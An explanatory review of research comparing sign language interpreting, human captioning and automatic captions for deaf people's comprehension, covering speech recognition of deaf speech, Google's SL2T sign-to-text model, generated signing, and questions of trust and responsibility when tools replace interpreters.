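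The deaf students got 53 per cent of the questions right with the interpreter, 67 per cent with C-Print and 56 per cent with both. C-Print's advantage over interpreting was about two questions in 15, too large to put down to chance. Some students who had both services said it was hard to decide which to watch.

Hearing students, who simply listened to the lecturer, scored 84 per cent. They also knew more before the lecture, scoring 86 per cent on a short test, against 63 per cent for the deaf students. When the researchers allowed for this, the hearing students still did significantly better.

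A second experiment at the same university did not repeat the advantage for C-Print. Sixty deaf students watched lectures on granular physics or imaging science, this time with slides, using an interpreter, C-Print or near-verbatim CART. They scored 74 per cent with interpreting, 72 per cent with C-Print and 65 per cent with CART, but the differences could all be due to chance.

These results don't show that the three services are equal, because each group had only 20 students and their scores varied widely. By a rough calculation, CART could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points better than interpreting to 22 points worse. The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to, since by the same calculation a true advantage of 5 to 9 points for C-Print over interpreting would fit both.

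A week later the students came back, studied notes from their own version of the lecture for as long as they liked, and took the test again. The CART transcripts of the two lectures were 2,853 and 2,020 words long, and the C-Print notes were a little over half as long. The students who had watched the interpreter got a note-taker's handwritten notes, which had 206 and 271 words and a couple of diagrams. On average, students spent 11 minutes on the CART transcripts, 7 on the C-Print notes and just over 4 on the handwritten ones. Scores rose by 2 to 6 points, with no significant difference between the groups, so there was no sign that a full transcript was better for revision than short handwritten notes.

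### Lessons and television news for school pupils

In the third experiment, a deaf teacher taught in Australian Sign Language, without an interpreter. Fifteen pupils aged 12 to 16 at a bilingual school had three 20-minute geography lessons, on London, Jakarta and Los Angeles. In each lesson, a third of them watched the teacher, a third watched the teacher and could also read C-Print, and a third sat with their backs to the teacher and only read C-Print. The groups swapped between lessons. Whichever way the pupils had learned, scores were between 40 and 45 per cent straight after the lesson and between 30 and 34 per cent a week later.

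The fourth experiment used clips from a Dutch news programme for young people. Twenty-eight deaf pupils took part, with an average age of almost 15, and their teachers had judged them all reasonable or good readers. They did better when the clips had an interpreter as well as captions. But the differences were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how many of the words pupils already knew. No pupils saw the interpreter without captions, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped more.

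| Share of questions answered correctly straight afterwards | Signing alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| College lectures without slides | 53% | 67% (C-Print) | 56% |
| College lectures with slides | 74% | 72% (C-Print), 65% (CART) | – |
| Geography lessons from a deaf teacher | 44% | 40% (C-Print) | 45% |
| Television news: content | – | 73% | 85% |
| Television news: new words | – | 60% | 74% |

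*Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Students' Memory of Lectures* (Stinson, Elliot and colleagues, 2008) compared C-Print with interpreting for secondary school and college students. Marschark and colleagues report that the secondary school students remembered more of a lecture with C-Print, but the college students showed no significant difference. Stinson and colleagues thought the younger students benefited because the text was fuller, stayed on the screen and came with a printout. The college students had more practice with different services, which may have cancelled out these advantages.

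The school results don't necessarily contradict each other. The Australian pupils learned directly from a teacher who signed, whereas Stinson's had to follow a hearing lecturer through an interpreter. Text might therefore have an advantage over interpreting but not over a signing teacher. Stinson's group also developed C-Print, and Stinson was one of Marschark's co-authors, so the Stinson and Marschark results are not fully independent.

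### What interpreters learned from an interpreter

Interpreters who took the same kind of test did far better than the deaf students. In an earlier experiment that Marschark and colleagues describe, 20 interpreters watched the soil mechanics and visual perception lectures through an interpreter, without the sound, and scored 90 per cent. Ten other interpreters who took the test without seeing a lecture scored 57 per cent, slightly more than the deaf students who had watched the interpreted lectures.

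The 90 per cent result shows that the signing contained almost everything a skilled viewer needed to answer the questions, so interpreters' omissions and mistakes probably weren't the main reason for the deaf students' low scores.

All the scores need caution because the 57 per cent shows that an educated person could get more than half the answers right from general knowledge and guesswork. The deaf students' score of 53 per cent therefore doesn't mean that they understood 53 per cent of the lecture. The researchers didn't test deaf students who hadn't seen the lecture, so we can't tell how much the lecture taught those who had.

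Marschark and his colleagues suspect that the way the lectures were organised was to blame, rather than the interpreting or the students' signing. In their view, hearing teachers organise lectures for hearing students, which may not suit what deaf students know or how they learn. The interpreters' high score only weakly supports this idea, because interpreters are fluent in both languages and spend their working lives concentrating on signing, and these ones could evidently answer many of the questions beforehand. The Australian pupils had a deaf teacher and still scored only 44 per cent, but no hearing class took the same test, so the questions may simply have been hard.

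Ordinary misunderstanding probably also plays a part. In another of the group's experiments, pairs of deaf students asked each other Trivial Pursuit questions, and the listener or viewer had to repeat each question immediately. Pairs who were both strong ASL users managed this 63 per cent of the time, pairs who both used speech 44 per cent, and mixed pairs 46 per cent. If two strong signers misunderstand more than a third of each other's one-sentence questions, a student could miss much of a 15-minute lecture for the same reasons.

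### Reading ability

The experiments give little evidence that good readers learn more from text and poor readers more from signing. In the second college experiment and the Australian one, better readers generally scored higher with every service, including those without text. In the first college experiment, the only significant relationship was that better readers tended to do worse with C-Print, which may be a chance result. Marschark and colleagues conclude that reading scores mainly reflected students' general command of language and academic ability.

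Norwood (1976) reached a similar conclusion 30 years earlier in *Comparison of an Interpreted and Captioned Newscast Among Deaf High School Graduates*. He showed deaf high school and college graduates a newscast with either captions or an interpreter, and found that their level of education determined how much they understood, whichever version they saw.

Background knowledge may explain part of the pattern. In a study that Marschark and his colleagues cite, deaf pupils in the fourth to sixth grades learned less from captions than hearing pupils did, even after the researchers accounted for reading level. A child who doesn't know what a reservoir is won't get much from the word, whether she reads it or sees an interpreter spell it.

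Reading ability could still matter a great deal when a school or hospital chooses a service. Nearly everyone in these experiments could read well enough to attend college or satisfy a teacher, so comparing them can't show how a signer who finds written English difficult would manage with text alone.

### Facts, procedures and technical words

Which service works best may also depend on what people have to learn. *Effect of video tutorial delivery method on D/HH students' content comprehension* (Almalhy, 2022) compared three groups, with a total of 54 deaf students at a Saudi university. All three groups watched the same five short videos, one with signing, one with captions and one with both. Three videos explained facts about cyberbullying. The other two taught procedures, such as how to turn on two-factor authentication for a social media account. Students took a multiple-choice quiz after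 each video and a longer exam after each set.

| Average score | Signing | Captions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: quizzes | 81% | 94% | 69% |
| Facts: exam | 92% | 97% | 84% |
| Procedures: quizzes | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| Procedures: exam | 90% | 79% | 72% |

Captions were best for the facts, though their lead over signing in the exam could be due to chance. Signing was clearly best for the procedures. Almalhy suggests this is because students were used to reading facts and following instructions in sign language. Students who had watched with captions told him in interviews that they had found the facts easy but some of the procedures difficult.

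Generalizing from this result would be risky. Each kind of knowledge was tested on only one topic, so the difference could come from the particular videos, or from an interpreter who was clearer about passwords than about bullying. Every student also saw the facts before the procedures. The procedure tests asked students to choose answers, such as the safest of four passwords, rather than change any settings themselves. As Almalhy notes, sign language interpreting is still a young profession in Saudi Arabia and deaf students there learn a mixture of sign systems, which may have made signing less effective for definitions than it would be elsewhere.

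Text has an obvious advantage in conveying technical vocabulary. Sadler (2009), in *Accuracy of Sign Interpreting and Real-Time Captioning of Science Videos*, asked CART captioners and sign language interpreters to work from three NASA videos for high school science classes that they had not seen before. She then counted the key science words that appeared in the captions and in the signing. The captioners kept significantly more of them.

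Sadler's count of the key words that captioners and interpreters delivered doesn't measure how much anybody understood. If a presenter says that light "refracts" in a lens, a captioner who types the word has delivered it, even if no pupil knows what it means. An interpreter who shows the light changing direction with her hands may have explained the idea better, but a count of key words could miss that. Still, pupils will need the word "refracts" when they read the textbook or sit the exam.

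Many technical terms have no established sign, so interpreters have to spell them with their fingers or agree on a sign with the student in advance. Pavani and Leonetti (2026), in *On the Coexistence of Captions and Sign Language as Accessibility Solutions*, point out that even skilled signers can find finger-spelling hard to follow. They give the example of mathematics, where a deaf student has to deal with the sign language, the written language and the language of mathematics at once. Vocabulary might also explain C-Print's success in the first Rochester experiment, where it did best with the lecture that seemed to contain more new terms. Marschark's team considered this explanation but thought the result more likely reflected how much deaf students differ from one another.

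### Text and signing together

Results are mixed on whether students do better with both text and an interpreter than with only one. The combination should help if text supplies the exact words and an interpreter makes the meaning clear. But students with both services did worse than those with text alone in the first Rochester experiment, and worse than those with either service alone in Almalhy's study. Some of the students Almalhy interviewed said the combination distracted them.

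Two other studies found that adding captions to signing helped. Debevc, Milošević and Kožuh (2015), in *A Comparison of Comprehension Processes in Sign Language Interpreter Videos*, showed 51 Slovenian signers four clips of an interpreter, two with captions and two without, and asked ten open questions after each. The 37 deaf participants averaged 3.4 correct answers without captions and 4.2 with them, while the 14 who were hard of hearing went from 4.2 to 6.0. Debevc and colleagues correctly describe these as improvements of 24 and 42 per cent, but the percentages make the gains sound larger than they were, since the deaf participants gained an average of only 0.8 correct answers out of ten.

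The Slovenian test depended heavily on memory. A clip about a hike mentioned the date, the distance, the length of the walk, the boots, the food and the time of return within a few sentences. Even hearing people who read the texts in a pilot test forgot or missed about two details in ten. Captions may have helped because they gave viewers a second chance to catch a number or a name. They made a clear difference for the clips about hiking and culture but not for those about shopping and sport. Debevc and colleagues did not test captions without an interpreter, so some participants might have done just as well with captions alone.

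The other positive result comes from *The Effects of Captions on Deaf Students' Content Comprehension* (Yoon and Kim, 2011), which tested 62 deaf adults who signed as their first language and had limited reading skills. Those who saw captions as well as signing understood more of an educational video than those who saw signing alone, and did not report a heavier mental load. This is the best evidence that captions can help signers who read poorly, at least when signing is also available.

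Pavani and Leonetti searched three databases for experiments in education that compared the combination of signing and captions with either one alone. Of 512 records, only four studies qualified. Three were the studies by Marschark, by Almalhy, and by Yoon and Kim. In the fourth, from 2004, deaf children and teenagers retold stories in sign language. Pictures improved the retelling, but adding signing to printed text did not. The reviewers conclude that there is too little evidence to say whether the combination is better or worse than either one alone.

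The review also reports that the best results most often came from conditions that included captions. This is weaker support for captions than it seems, because one of the cases listed is the Dutch news experiment, where both versions had captions, so the better version was bound to include them. The review also overstates how much captions helped in Yoon and Kim's study. It attributes about 55 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores to captions, but the published test result (t = 2.16, with 62 people) works out at about 7 per cent.

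The number of things students had to watch may explain the mixed results. The Slovenian clips showed only an interpreter against a white background, with captions in the same picture. Almalhy's videos also contained animations, so students with both services had three moving sources to follow. In the first Rochester experiment, students had to look back and forth between a projected interpreter and a laptop. No study has varied the number of sources while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

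Research on hearing students makes the guess more plausible. Marschark and his colleagues cite experiments in which hearing students learned less from pictures with written text than from pictures with a spoken explanation, because they could look at a picture while listening but not while reading. A deaf student has this problem in every illustrated lecture, even with only one service, because she can't examine a diagram while watching the interpreter describe it.

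Pavani and Leonetti describe SlidePacer, a system that builds pauses into a presentation for this reason. When the lecturer asks for the next slide, the current one stays on the screen until the interpreter signals that she has finished, and then a little longer so that students can look at it.

### From typed text to automatic captions

No published experiment seems to have directly compared how well people understand automatic captions with how well they understand an interpreter. Trained people produced the text in the Rochester and Australian experiments, and the captions in the Saudi and Slovenian videos were prepared in advance. A college that cited these results to justify replacing its interpreters with captioning software would be relying on several untested assumptions.

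One assumption is that automatic captions work as well as typed text. Automatic captions keep nearly every word, so CART is a closer comparison than C-Print. CART had the lowest score of the three services in the second Rochester experiment, but this may be due to chance or to the display, which showed only 10 lines at a time for CART and 25 for C-Print. The number of lines can matter. *The Benefit to the Deaf of Real-Time Captions* reports that students did 4.3 per cent better on a memory test with four lines of captions than with two.

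The people who provided the services were also unusually good. Marschark's team asked managers to recommend outstanding operators, captioners and interpreters, and the Australian operator rehearsed each lesson. Captioning software would probably make more serious errors than these operators did, but many school interpreters are less skilled than the ones in the experiments. A school may be choosing between faulty captions and a weak interpreter, and none of these studies shows which would teach a pupil more.

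The participants were not typical of deaf and hard-of-hearing people either. Most were severely or profoundly deaf signers, and nearly all could read reasonably well. Almalhy turned away 18 of his 72 volunteers because their reading or signing was not good enough, and he excluded anyone who could benefit from a hearing aid or had a cochlear implant. Kushalnagar, Lasecki and Bigham (2013), in *Accessibility Evaluation of Classroom Captions*, note that live captions are usually the choice of people who lost their hearing as adults or who don't sign, so experiments that compare captions with signing are of little use to these people. People who sign but read little English have the most to lose if captions replace interpreters, but only Yoon and Kim's study clearly included them.

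The material was also easy to caption. One person spoke at a time, usually on a recording, and the students rarely had to reply. The software and the deaf person face different demands in a seminar or a medical appointment.

*Exploration of Automatic Speech Recognition for Deaf and Hard of Hearing Students* (Butler, Trager and Behm, 2019) comes closest to a classroom trial of automatic captions alongside interpreters. The researchers added the captions to biology and statistics courses at Rochester in which deaf students already had interpreters or human captioners. The text appeared next to the lecturer's slides and on students' own devices. The researchers had adapted the recogniser to each course with glossaries and earlier transcripts, and it got 85 to 90 per cent of words right. Twenty-six students filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed eight in depth.

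Students used the captions to catch things they had missed from the interpreter and to see the lecturer's exact words. Three of the signers said that reading was less of a strain than continuously watching an interpreter. But seven of the eight interviewees named inaccuracy as the main problem, and errors in key terms were the most serious. "Mitosis" became "my toast" and "meiosis" became "my hostess". Such an error may make a biology student lose the sense of a whole passage, even if every other word is right.

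Butler and colleagues also showed students passages with different numbers of errors. Almost all (96 per cent) accepted passages with more than 90 per cent of words right, but only 69 per cent accepted an accuracy of 85 to 89 per cent, and 33 per cent accepted 80 to 84 per cent. Recognisers have improved since then, and in Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 test their average accuracy for native English lecturers was above 90 per cent. Accuracy would be lower when a classmate asked a question from the back of the room.

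Butler and her co-authors asked students whether they would accept automatic captions at the accuracy they had experienced. Of 26 students, 21 would accept them as an addition to other services, and 16 of 25 would accept them as the only service. The researchers did not test what the students had learned, and the students had formed their opinions in classes where an interpreter or a human captioner was there to convey what the captions missed.

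## Two-way conversation, deaf speech and automatic sign language translation

Captions show a deaf person what others say but don't convey her replies. A deaf engineer who reads every word of a project meeting on her laptop still has to get a turn and needs a way to answer. She can speak, type, use an interpreter or, since August 2026, use a phone that turns her signing into English text.

### Getting a turn to speak

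Hearing people usually leave about a fifth of a second between speakers' turns. Nobody can plan an answer that fast, so listeners predict how the sentence will end and prepare their reply while the other person is still talking. The pitch of the voice and the rhythm of the last few words help them judge when to start speaking.

A caption reader gets those last words late. Suppose the manager asks, "Who can go to Leeds on Thursday?" and the captions run two seconds behind. By the time "Thursday" appears on the engineer's screen, a hearing colleague who answered after the usual 0.2-second gap has been talking for 1.8 seconds. At an ordinary lecturing speed, that is four or five words, enough for "I can, I'm there anyway." The engineer may have been the better choice, but she now has to interrupt to say so. Faster captions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even a delay of 0.4 seconds,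 which is fast for current word-by-word captions, is twice the usual gap, and she needs more time to read the words and look up.

Captions also make it hard to tell when a turn is over. They stop moving when the manager has finished, but also when he pauses to think or when the recogniser is waiting for more sound. The engineer could usually tell the difference by looking at his face, but she cannot do that while reading the captions.

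Delay causes fewer problems in a conversation between two people, because nobody else can take the turn. It can still cause trouble if the hearing person doesn't know to wait for it. A doctor who gets no answer for two seconds may think the patient is confused and rephrase the question, just as the patient starts to answer the first version.

Interpreters also lag by about two seconds or more, so the engineer wouldn't see the manager's question any sooner in sign than in captions with a two-second delay. But when she raises her hands to sign an answer, the interpreter can immediately say aloud, "Can I come in here?", and hearing people tend to stop for a voice. The interpreter can also ask people to speak one at a time, as the one in Metzger's college class did. This works only if the interpreter is confident enough to interrupt a manager. It would help both caption readers and signers if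 the chair asked people to raise their hands and waited a few seconds after each question.

### How recognisers handle deaf people's speech

Many deaf people answer by voice. Relatives and close colleagues get used to how they speak, but strangers may not understand them. An obvious remedy is to have the software caption the deaf person's speech as well.

This works badly for many speakers. In *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on 850 recordings from 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people. The table shows the average word error rate across the four services.

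| Speakers | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 5.0% |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing, all | 52.6% |
| – with highly intelligible speech | 9.5% |
| – with moderately intelligible speech | 46.6% |
| – with speech of low intelligibility | 85.9% |
| – deaf before learning to speak | 80.5% |
| – lost their hearing later | 37.1% |
| – communicate only by speaking | 19.7% |
| – both speak and sign | 51.5% |
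| – mainly sign | 70.2% |

Accuracy varied enormously around the average. The services did about as well with the most intelligible deaf speakers as with hearing ones, so someone who lost some of her hearing at 70 may be captioned without trouble. For people who were deaf before they learned to speak, the services got four words in five wrong, too many for a reader to reconstruct a sentence.

The ways of dividing the speakers overlap, since people deaf from infancy are more likely to sign and often have less intelligible speech, so the table doesn't show three separate effects. Each figure also depends on few people, because only 24 speakers were split into two or three groups. The services have changed since then, but Wu and Jain (2026), in *EvolveCaptions*, still describe current recognisers as consistently worse on deaf people's speech.

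Speech recognisers struggle with deaf speech in large part because developers train them mostly on fluent speech by people who can hear themselves. Someone who has never heard speech clearly has to learn to speak partly by sight and touch, and can't fully check their own speech by ear. Their rhythm, pitch and consonants may all differ from what the recogniser was trained on. Deaf speakers may differ just as much from one another, so adding a few of their voices to the training data won't cover everyone.

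Unclear speech also makes the recogniser rely more on context, so "I stopped the tablets" might appear as "I started the tablets". An 85-year-old man in Wu and Jain's study said the software sometimes changed his word "because it doesn't fit the context".

The deaf person can at least catch an error of this kind if she reads English, because she knows what she said. But she often can't tell when the captions have misreported the doctor, and the doctor often can't tell when they have misreported her. A clinic that uses captions in both directions should therefore show both people the same text, so that each can check their own words.

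### Training the software on one person's voice

Speech recognition software can learn an individual's speech from recordings of that person. Older projects asked people to record long lists of sentences in advance, which could take hours. Wu and Jain instead tried to collect recordings of speech that the software had misrecognised.

In their system, EvolveCaptions, Whisper captions a deaf speaker live. A hearing partner corrects wrong words on the screen, which turns them yellow, or marks doubtful ones in red. The deaf speaker can accept a correction, change it or restore the original. For each corrected word, GPT-4 then writes a short clause that contains it. If Whisper wrote "fok" for "fork", the clause might be "She picked up the fork from the table." The deaf speaker records the clause or skips it. The system retrains its copy of Whisper on the new recordings in less than a minute and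 uses it for the next stretch of conversation.

Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people tested the system in online sessions of about 90 minutes, each paired with one of six hearing partners. They read five scripts of about 600 words aloud and recorded clauses after each of the first four. The median word error rate fell from 49.5 per cent on the first script to 34.5 per cent on the fifth, and every participant's rate was lower at the end than at the start. The training recordings totalled about four and a half minutes of speech per person.

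Wu and Jain also ran the final readings through the original recogniser and a version trained on other people's atypical speech. The personal version beat both for all 12 speakers, so practice at reading aloud doesn't explain the improvement.

Wu and Jain did not, however, compare clauses built from the recogniser's errors with the same amount of ordinary sentences. Earlier work they cite found that three or four minutes of a person's speech was enough to reach a usable accuracy for most participants, so any recordings might have helped about as much. In that case, the live corrections would be useful for the conversation but unnecessary for training the recogniser.

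An error rate of 34.5 per cent is still too high for a medical history. The researchers used a small version of Whisper so they could retrain it quickly, and a larger one might make far fewer errors both before and after retraining. But the participants read from scripts, which is easier to caption than spontaneous talk. All of them already used spoken English, and ten of the 12 described themselves as hard of hearing, so the study provides little evidence about people who mainly sign.

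The method also takes work from both people. Hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or marks per session, and a partner who can't understand the speaker can't correct the captions. One participant called the recording "tiring". Others would do it for work meetings full of technical terms but not for casual conversation, and expected to record less once the system had adapted to their voice. Before that, they had slowed down, over-articulated, rehearsed or given up and typed, which was also tiring. One woman said that when captions failed in work meetings, she became anxious that she was pronouncing words badly.

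Training a speech recogniser on one person's speech suits recurring conversations, such as weekly meetings with the same colleagues. It is little help to someone who arrives at a hospital at night, unless she has her trained recogniser on her phone.

### From signing to English text

For people who mainly sign, software that turns signing into text could be more useful than better recognition of their speech. In October 2023, *Automatic Sign Language Translation Perspectives* reported that no viable system existed. Google released one for the Pixel 11 phone on 12 August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) explains how the model, SL2T (sign-language-to-text), works.

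The phone's camera films the signer, and a program on the phone locates points on the hands, arms, torso, head and face in each frame. The phone sends only the coordinates of these points to a server and discards the video immediately. The server receives something like a moving stick figure with detailed hands and a face. This keeps the signer's appearance private, but the content of the conversation still leaves the phone.

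The model on the server then translates the sequence of coordinates directly into English. Many earlier systems first converted the signing into glosses, which are written labels for individual signs, and translated those. Glosses lose information, such as the raised eyebrows that turn a statement into a question, or where a signer describing a collision placed the two cars. Skipping this step lets Google train the model on any signed video with a translation, without paying experts to label each sign.

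Finally, the English appears as streaming text while the person is still signing. The text can go into Gboard, Google's on-screen keyboard, where people can sign a message or web search instead of typing it. Or it can go into Live Transcribe, a captioning app for face-to-face conversations. Yuan (2026) says in *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* that users sign to the front camera and the translation appears on the outer display. The model accepts one-handed signing, since the other hand may be holding the phone.

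Google DeepMind trained SL2T on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. *YouTube-SL-25* (2024) describes a public collection of just over 3,000 hours. Google DeepMind reports that training on many sign languages together worked better than training on one. So far, the phones translate only ASL into English.

### What the benchmark score means

SL2T scored 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a test that Tanzer (2024) built from English sentences about subjects such as travel, sport and science. Five certified deaf interpreters translated the sentences into ASL on video, with five to six hours of preparation for every hour of recording. A model translates the signing back into English, and a program called BLEURT rates how close the result is in meaning to the original sentence, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the sentences were right.

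Tanzer's own model scored 37.2 in 2024, and the leading general-purpose models of that year showed almost no understanding of ASL. He also asked a deaf native signer with professional experience in sign language education to translate 40 of the clips. The signer's translations scored 64.6, which is lower than SL2T's score.

That comparison makes SL2T look more dependable than the test can show. The test involves one person and 40 sentences, and BLEURT compares each translation with the English that the interpreters started from, so a faithful translation in different words can lose points. Tanzer thought the human translations looked good despite their modest scores. Some of the differences came from the interpreters' translation into ASL, and some from real misreadings. In one clip, the angle of the signer's hand made "6,500" look like "2,500".

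Google DeepMind published some of SL2T's mistakes:

| Original English | SL2T's translation | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| "bird of prey" | "eats grey" | Rapid finger-spelling |
| "with claws like the Velociraptor" | "like a velociraptor" | A classifier, a handshape that depicts an object or its movement |
| "The games kicked off" | "Games start" | No context to show the tense |

These faults would matter at a medical appointment. Signers often fingerspell the names of drugs, and a doctor who reads "My chest hurts" will act differently from one who reads "My chest hurt". ASL signers often establish the time only once, at the start of a story, so an isolated clip may lack information that a viewer would have had in the conversation. *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2024) argues that single-sentence clips are often hard even for human signers to understand,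 which makes mistakes about tense partly a fault of the test.

In other respects the test is easier than real use. The five signers were professionals who had rehearsed, filmed themselves in good conditions and signed with both hands. A patient in pain may hesitate, start again, sign with one hand and move out of the frame. ASL also varies by region and community. Black ASL has its own features, and some people's signing stays close to English. Google DeepMind trained the model on a range of dialects and levels of fluency and worked on left-handed and one-handed signing, but a test with five people can't cover all this variety. The company also says it reduced the delay and the risk that the model would produce text when nobody is signing. Conversation depends on both, but the announcement gives no figures for either.

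### Where sign-to-text is safe to use

A signer who reads English well can notice "eats grey" in the translation and sign the sentence again. If it's a text message, she can correct it before sending. Someone who finds written English difficult has more to gain from signing instead of typing, but is less able to see that the translation is wrong. The hearing person can't check it either, because the English is fluent and he doesn't know ASL.

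Google set up an advisory committee of deaf organisations and specialists, and together they wrote an impact report on SL2T's abilities and limitations in Gboard and Live Transcribe. A week after the release, the translation-industry outlet Slator covered it in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026). Read literally, the limit in that headline allows a web search, a message to a friend or an order in a café, but excludes a diagnosis, consent to an operation, a police interview or a court hearing, where one wrong word can do lasting harm.

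The limit conflicts with one of the main hopes for the technology, which is that it could help when no interpreter is available. *Automatic Sign Language Translation Perspectives* gave the examples of rural patients who can't find an interpreter and emergencies that leave no time to book one. These conversations are high-stakes, but the alternative may be a handwritten note or no communication at all. A nurse who uses a phone translator to ask where it hurts while an interpreter is on the way takes a different risk from a hospital that cancels the interpreter because it has the translator.

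Access to the tool is growing quickly. Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter*, reports that on 1 December Google extended it to selected Samsung, Motorola and older Pixel phones. SL2T translates only what the deaf person signs, so Schenck is wrong to tell readers that their phone can be an "on-demand ASL interpreter". Live Transcribe shows the hearing person's reply as English text, so a patient who needs an interpreter because she reads little English would still have to read English.

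Text on a phone also doesn't help much with getting a turn in the conversation. Google DeepMind's testers found signing faster and more natural than typing, which shortens the wait for a reply. But in the project meeting, the engineer's answer would appear on a screen her colleagues may not be looking at. Unless the phone reads it aloud, she has to get their attention first.

### Generated signing

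Generated signing works in the other direction, showing a deaf viewer an artificial signer in place of English captions. Software usually produces it in several stages, and each can introduce mistakes. The table shows the stages of translating "Don't drive if you feel dizzy" into ASL.

| Stage | What it should produce | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The English sentence | The word "don't" disappears |
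| Translation | The condition first, with raised eyebrows, then the instruction with a headshake | The signs follow English order, or the facial grammar is missing |
| Movement | A moving skeleton with the positions of hands, body and face | A slightly wrong handshape or path resembles a different sign |
| Picture | A video of a lifelike signer or an animated figure | Fingers blur, or the face hardly moves |

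A missing facial expression or head movement can change what a sentence means. In ASL, signers can negate a statement by shaking their head while they sign it, without a separate sign for "not". If the software leaves out the headshake, the viewer sees a clearly signed statement with the opposite meaning.

In *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers*, Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues say that existing systems often fail because they translate grammar poorly, omit facial and body cues and produce unconvincing movement. Their own system uses a language model to determine the hand signs and expressions, then generates a skeleton and, from that, video. They tested it with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and report significant progress, but also critical faults that must be fixed before it meets users' needs.

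The use of space in signing is difficult for translation software because a location keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. Suppose a doctor says, "The nurse will phone the pharmacist. Then she'll tell her which dose to prepare." An interpreter might place the nurse on her left and the pharmacist on her right, then move the sign for "tell" from left to right. Software that translates each sentence separately could lose those positions and move the sign the other way, so that the pharmacist seems to be instructing the nurse. *DiscoSign* (2026), from Apple, addresses this by keeping track of locations across sentences, but it produces glosses, which another program still has to turn into visible signing.

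Live use adds delay to these problems. Like an interpreter, the software has to wait for the condition at the end of "Don't drive if you feel dizzy". It also has to wait for the recogniser to settle on the words, and then generate the movement. A wrong caption can change on the screen a second later, but a signer can only stop and correct a signing mistake, and viewers would need to recognise the correction clearly.

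Companies are nevertheless starting to offer generated signing for live video. In *G&L CEO Alexander Leschinsky talks AI-powered sign language*, Nathans-Kelly (2026) interviewed the head of a German streaming company before it presented a digital signer for German Sign Language at a trade show in September. Signapse, which sells sign language translation technology, advises businesses to use it alongside interpreters, who it says remain crucial "in interactive or high-stakes communication". This advice is more persuasive from Signapse than it would be from an interpreters' association, because the company has a commercial reason to claim more for its technology.

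Recorded announcements are a more suitable use, because a fluent signer can check each one before the public sees it. For anything live, buyers should ask for comprehension tests as well as viewers' ratings. In a useful trial, deaf viewers would watch the same material with generated signing, a human interpreter or captions, then answer questions about it, as in Marschark and colleagues' comparison of interpreting and typed text.

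A hospital might combine the two technologies, using SL2T to translate the patient's signing for the doctor and an artificial signer to translate the doctor's speech for the patient. If the doctor asked about the patient's mother and the artificial signer mistranslated the question as one about her brother, the doctor would receive an answer in good English about the wrong person, and nobody in the room would know both languages well enough to notice.

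## Trust and responsibility when a tool replaces an interpreter

People who depend on captions are usually the least able to notice errors in them. Suppose a nurse in a surgical mask tells a deaf patient, "Stop the blood thinner five days before the operation," and the tablet shows "nine days". Both numbers are plausible and they sound alike, and the mask hides the lip movement that would distinguish them. A hearing patient would notice that the text didn't match the voice, but the deaf patient has only the text. The nurse could correct the error, but she is looking at the patient's chart. A patient who follows the caption spends four extra days off the drug, at greater risk of a blood clot.

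### Which errors people notice

Readers often catch errors that make no sense. The biology students who read "my toast" for "mitosis" could tell that something was wrong, even if they couldn't work out what the lecturer had said. A caption that wrongly reads "nine days" still makes sense, so readers have no such clue. Bernstein and Liebenthal found that lip-readers tend to be less sure of their worse guesses, but a wrong caption normally appears in the same clear type as a correct one.

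A deaf patient can't check either captions or an interpreter's signing against the nurse's speech. If the interpreter mishears "five" as "nine", the patient sees a clear and fluent "nine", and the nurse doesn't know ASL. Often only the interpreter could notice the error, but when Locker retested three interpreters after two weeks, they did not recognise phrases they had mistranslated.

As with captions, nonsense is easier to detect than plausible errors. In September 2017, officials in Manatee County, Florida, asked a lifeguard with a deaf brother to sign a televised hurricane briefing. Deaf viewers saw signs such as "pizza" and "monster" among the warnings and complained, but the hearing officials beside the lifeguard had no way of knowing that his signs were wrong.

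An interpreter who knows she has missed a number can ask the nurse to repeat it, and the patient can ask the interpreter, "Did she say five or nine?" With captions, the patient has to ask the nurse, and will do so only if she already doubts the caption.

### Certification, confidentiality and records

In the United States, the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf certifies interpreters who pass its examinations. Its code of conduct requires them to keep conversations confidential and to accept only work they are competent to do. Clients can complain to the Registry, which can revoke an interpreter's certification.

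These safeguards are weaker than they sound. Federal disability rules require a "qualified" interpreter, meaning one who can interpret accurately and impartially with the necessary vocabulary, but they don't require certification. A complaint also depends on someone noticing the mistake. And in a small deaf community, a patient may know the interpreter socially and not want them at an appointment about a miscarriage or a drinking problem, however discreet the interpreter is.

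| | Certified interpreter | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Examination of the person's interpreting | Error rates, usually on recordings of other people |
| Confidentiality | Professional code, with a complaints procedure | Privacy law and the supplier's contract |
| Doubt during the conversation | She can ask the speaker, and either side can ask her | The reader has to ask the speaker |
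| Record afterwards | Usually none | A transcript, if someone keeps it |

Captions have the advantage in the last row. If the patient with the blood thinner has a clot, her transcript will show "nine days", whereas nobody can replay an interpreter's signing unless someone filmed it. But the transcript alone doesn't prove that the nurse said "five". The hospital would need to keep the sound too. Some patients don't want a hospital or a software company to have a recording of their appointment, but deleting records to protect their privacy makes it harder to establish who made a mistake.

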